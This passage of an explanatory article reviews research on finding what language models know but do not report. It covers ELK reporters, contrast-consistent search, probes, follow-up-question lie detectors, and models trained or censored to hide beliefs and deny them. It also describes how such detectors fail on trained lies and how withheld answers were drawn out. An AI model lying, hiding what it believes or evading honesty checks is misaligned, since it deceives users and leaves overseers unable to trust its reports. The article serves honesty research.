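Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. They described this argument as far from conclusive, and thought some check might still make honesty the easiest strategy. They were more hopeful about examining why a reporter is consistent. A translator's answers fit together because the predictor's calculations do, whereas a simulator has to search for a consistent story. But they had no precise definition of a reason for consistency.

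For practical use, they suggested training several reporters in different ways and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. This is the opposite of trusting the most common answer. A reporter that mentions tampering that no human could see is unlikely to be simulating a human, so its answer deserves attention even if all the others disagree.

This scenario is a worst case. It shows that a false answer can be stable for a reason other than poor recall, but it isn't evidence that today's models simulate human beliefs.

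### Searching inside the model for truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in a model's activations instead of its answers. Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. The researchers' method, contrast-consistent search, needs no correct answers to learn from. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

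The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A small classifier, called a probe, reads the activations for each text and gives the probability that the text is true. If these probabilities are $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", training adjusts the probe to reduce

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises indecision. The table shows the loss for some possible outputs on the question about cats.

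| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows show why the loss needs both terms. With only the first term, a probe could assign 0.5 to every statement, and with only the second, it could label every statement false. To get a final answer, the method averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which gives an 85 percent chance of "Yes" in the top row.

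The last two rows have the same perfect loss, although they correspond to opposite answers about whether cats are mammals. So the loss doesn't show which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose without knowing any answers.

A probe could also reach a perfect loss by detecting whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each one, and did the same for the "No" texts.

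Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one option. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent. In another test, the prompts began with several wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 80 percent. UnifiedQA seems to have had knowledge that it didn't report, but the evidence comes from only one model, because the wrong answers did little to mislead most of the others.

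### Why other features pass the same test

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. (Sebastian Farquhar also led the work on semantic entropy.) Take any rule $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and build a probe with

$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h.$$

Substituting these into the loss gives

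$$L = \big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0 + 0 = 0.$$

The second term is zero because $h$ or $1-h$ is always 0. The probe's final answer is $h$ itself. Suppose the rule is to answer "Yes" if the question has an odd number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe answers "No" with complete confidence and consistency, and its loss is zero.

A second theorem shows that anyone can convert a trained probe into one that follows any other rule without changing a symmetrical version of the loss. Both theorems concern which probes could exist, and they don't show which one training will find or that a simple probe can always read the rule from the activations. Truth might still be the easiest feature to find, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it is.

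Researchers gave the model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. This prompt made her opinion unusually prominent by describing her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get such a clear result. Even when a prompt described only Alice's general attitude to companies, without stating her opinion in the particular case, almost half of the probes learned to predict what she would say about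 them.

The consistency condition may have contributed little even when the method worked. A standard technique that only finds the direction in which the activations vary most made similar predictions. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that this technique was 97 to 98 percent as effective on the original tests.

The proof also applies to questions that an interviewer asks in words. If a model answers that the botanist was born in 1871 and not in any other year, its answers follow some rule, which could be to report the stored fact, repeat the biography's misprint, agree with the user, or give the most common belief. More elaborate checks exclude silly rules such as counting letters, but they can't exclude a coherent set of false beliefs. A model that faithfully plays a medieval physician could pass every logical check and still be wrong about the circulation of the blood.

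Newer methods that work without correct answers have similar problems. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a deliberately impossible test in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two. The method failed because nothing in the model connected the sun with the quality of a poem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that every method it tested lost accuracy when the data contained a more prominent feature than the one the researchers wanted. For instance, when the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as well as they matched sexual explicitness.

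### Right answers that a model never gives

Researchers who do have the correct answers can measure how much more a model holds than it reports. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, start from pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. Some scoring method rates each answer, and knowledge is the share of pairs that it ranks the right way round:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

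An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it generates an answer or says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by more than chance could explain.

One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, because the model strongly favoured "BMW". The probability of saying "True" ranked five correctly, and a probe on the activations ranked all eight.

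The full experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The probe always gave a higher $K$ than the best external score, by 40 percent on average. A 40 percent gap would mean, for example, ranking 70 percent of pairs correctly instead of 50 percent. The gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

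For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer by hand, and for 9 percent of questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Repeating those questions would almost never help an interviewer, because the model almost never gives the right answer.

A probe can only rank answers that someone supplies, so the result is closer to recognition than to recall. A top ranking also doesn't always mean that the model is sure. In the Volvo example, the probe gave the top-ranked answer only a 46.5 percent chance of being correct. Choosing the top-ranked answer from the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have been 32 percent if the correct answer had been added to the list whenever it was missing.

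### Hidden knowledge or a badly set threshold

Some knowledge that looks hidden is already in the model's output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, 1,200 logical arguments, half of them valid, and asked whether each conclusion followed. The model answered "yes" every time, so its answers were useless, but a probe given one valid and one invalid conclusion ranked the valid one higher 96 percent of the time.

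Villuri and colleagues then compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" just before answering. The gap between these scores ranked the conclusions correctly 89 percent of the time. The model always said "yes" because the gap was always on the "yes" side of the threshold. Moving only this threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent, without using the activations. Putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well, mainly by shifting the scores towards the threshold. In an eight-billion-parameter version, the probe ranked conclusions less than one percentage point better than the scores did.

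A witness who says "yes" to every question presents the same problem, because the witness may remember the events quite well but set the threshold for saying "no" too high. As in the Haifa experiment, an interviewer can recover much of the knowledge missing from the plain answers by collecting confidence ratings.

This doesn't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings, which don't change when a threshold moves, and the external scores already included the model's output probabilities. A stronger challenge is Villuri and colleagues' finding that when models wrote free answers instead of "yes" or "no", ten visible features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. A probe may therefore be detecting what correct answers tend to look like. Training a classifier on the same ten features of the candidate answers in *Inside-Out*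 would show how much this affects its results.

We also can't expect a probe to detect stored falsehoods. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites research in which a model's internal states looked the same when it retrieved a false fact as when it answered correctly. If the weights contain the misprinted birth year, they may not contain the correct one for a probe to find.

### Fifty unrelated questions

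In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a lie detector based on follow-up questions. After a suspected lie, the interviewer asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A classifier then uses how strongly the model favours "yes" or "no" on each one to predict whether it lied. The idea is that having just lied changes a model's later answers in a recognisable way. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving report that the original classifier scored 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal. This is a ranking score like those for semantic entropy, so 0.5 is chance.

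Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this method and three others on much newer models. They define a lie as a false statement the model believes is false. This makes testing difficult, because a model trained to say the sky is green might believe it or produce the words with no belief either way. They therefore trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only cases where the belief was visible in the model's thinking.

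The table compares three of the detectors on lies the model was prompted to tell and on lies it learned in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels honest.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking score, prompted lies | Ranking score, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
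| 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

All three did well on prompted lies, and across 31 models they tended to do better on the more capable models. On trained lies, the unrelated questions did no better than chance. The probe on the answer still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, so its failure was partly due to a threshold that no longer fitted.

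The fourth detector, another model that read the whole transcript including the thinking, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. Cooney and colleagues point out that the comparison favours this detector, since they had chosen cases where the thinking revealed the belief. Lies would be much harder to detect this way if the thinking did not reveal it.

A competition in July 2026 produced a similar ranking. According to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, an account by one of the leading teams, a baseline detector using unrelated questions had an average ranking score of 0.567. Each of the five probes the team tested did significantly worse than chance on at least one dataset, rating honest answers as more suspicious than lies. The team's best method without access to activations scored 0.926. It had a small model answer the question independently, break the suspect model's reply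 into separate claims and judge whether any of them was false or misleading.

EleutherAI reasonably doubts that this is really lie detection. The small model mostly checks facts, so it may flag a mistaken model as lying. It also can't detect a lie unless it has the correct answer. If its training data included the same misprinted biography, it will accept 1871 from a model that learned 1874 but does not report it.

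### Asking a model whether it lied

Asking follow-up questions is the simplest way to detect lies, but Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that this method is as hard to evaluate as methods that look inside the model, because an experimenter still has to know what the model believed when it answered. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) deals with this by first asking neutrally what the model believes, then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models gave more accurate answers on this test but were not more honest under pressure.

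In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure to collect lies in 12 kinds of situation. They then trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. Training raised the ranking score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it included, but the score reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, hardly better than asking without any training. More varied training examples didn't help.

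Changing who the question was about did help. Models of every size were better at judging whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than at answering "Did you lie?", possibly because a model playing a role stays in character when addressed directly. The largest model in the test, Qwen3 235B, scored at least 0.98 with simple prompts. This is a better way to use a change of perspective than giving the model an expert role, because it doesn't require the model to recall anything new.

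Some of the supposed lies may have been confabulations. In one experiment, a model learned from earlier examples that a star marks the right answer. When the experimenters put the star beside a wrong answer, the model chose it and gave a plausible explanation that never mentioned the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the calculation that writes the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice. If so, the omission was not a lie, and no amount of training could teach the model to report the reason.

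The labels were unreliable. About a quarter of them changed when a stronger model reviewed the candidate lies with full information. Many answers that had seemed to change to please the user had probably changed at random.

### Getting a withheld answer

Recognising a lie doesn't reveal what the model is withholding. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the truth from models whose Chinese developers had already trained them to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models often made false statements about these subjects but occasionally answered correctly, so they had evidently stored at least some of the facts.

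The researchers asked 90 such questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model. Three techniques increased truthful answers most reliably:

- They removed the markers that make a text a chat, so that the model simply continued a document.
- They put 16 of the model's own truthful answers to unrelated questions in the context window.
- They trained the model further on honest answers about other subjects.

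The strongest techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek R1, but none removed every falsehood. The 16 examples contained nothing about the censored subjects, so they can't have supplied the missing facts. They may have helped partly in the same way as Villuri and colleagues' worked examples, by making the model more likely to give an answer it already favoured to some degree. Removing the chat markers resembles writing the user's turn, a technique that Cywiński and colleagues tested.

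The censored models could also classify their own answers as true or false almost as well as an uncensored model. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* summarises Anthropic tests with similar results. General honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27 to 65 percent. Models that had learned to lie could still recognise their lies when asked separately, with ranking scores of 0.82 to 0.88.

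Censored models are a serious problem for any method that relies on the most frequent answer. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that the models usually got wrong, so on many of them the repeated answer is the official falsehood and the rare one is true. An interviewer who asked ten times and kept the majority answer would discard knowledge the model has but usually does not report. The rare answer could equally be a confabulation, so the interviewer needs to check it against other sources before accepting or discarding it.

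An interviewer can also set a task that uses the information without asking for it, as an unexpected question does with a suspect. One of Cooney and colleagues' models had learned to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. Across a range of such tasks, the newer of the two base models revealed the gender it had learned in 78 percent of cases and the older one in 60 percent. French requires a masculine or feminine form here, so an interviewer should give the same task to an unmodified model to see which form it uses by default.

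The interviewer could ask how old the botanist was when she published a certain book in 1900, or when she left school in 1890. The model might make up a single age. But if its answers to several such questions, each asked in a fresh context window, all imply that she was born in 1874, and it still answers 1871 when asked directly, then 1871 is probably not the only birth year it has stored.
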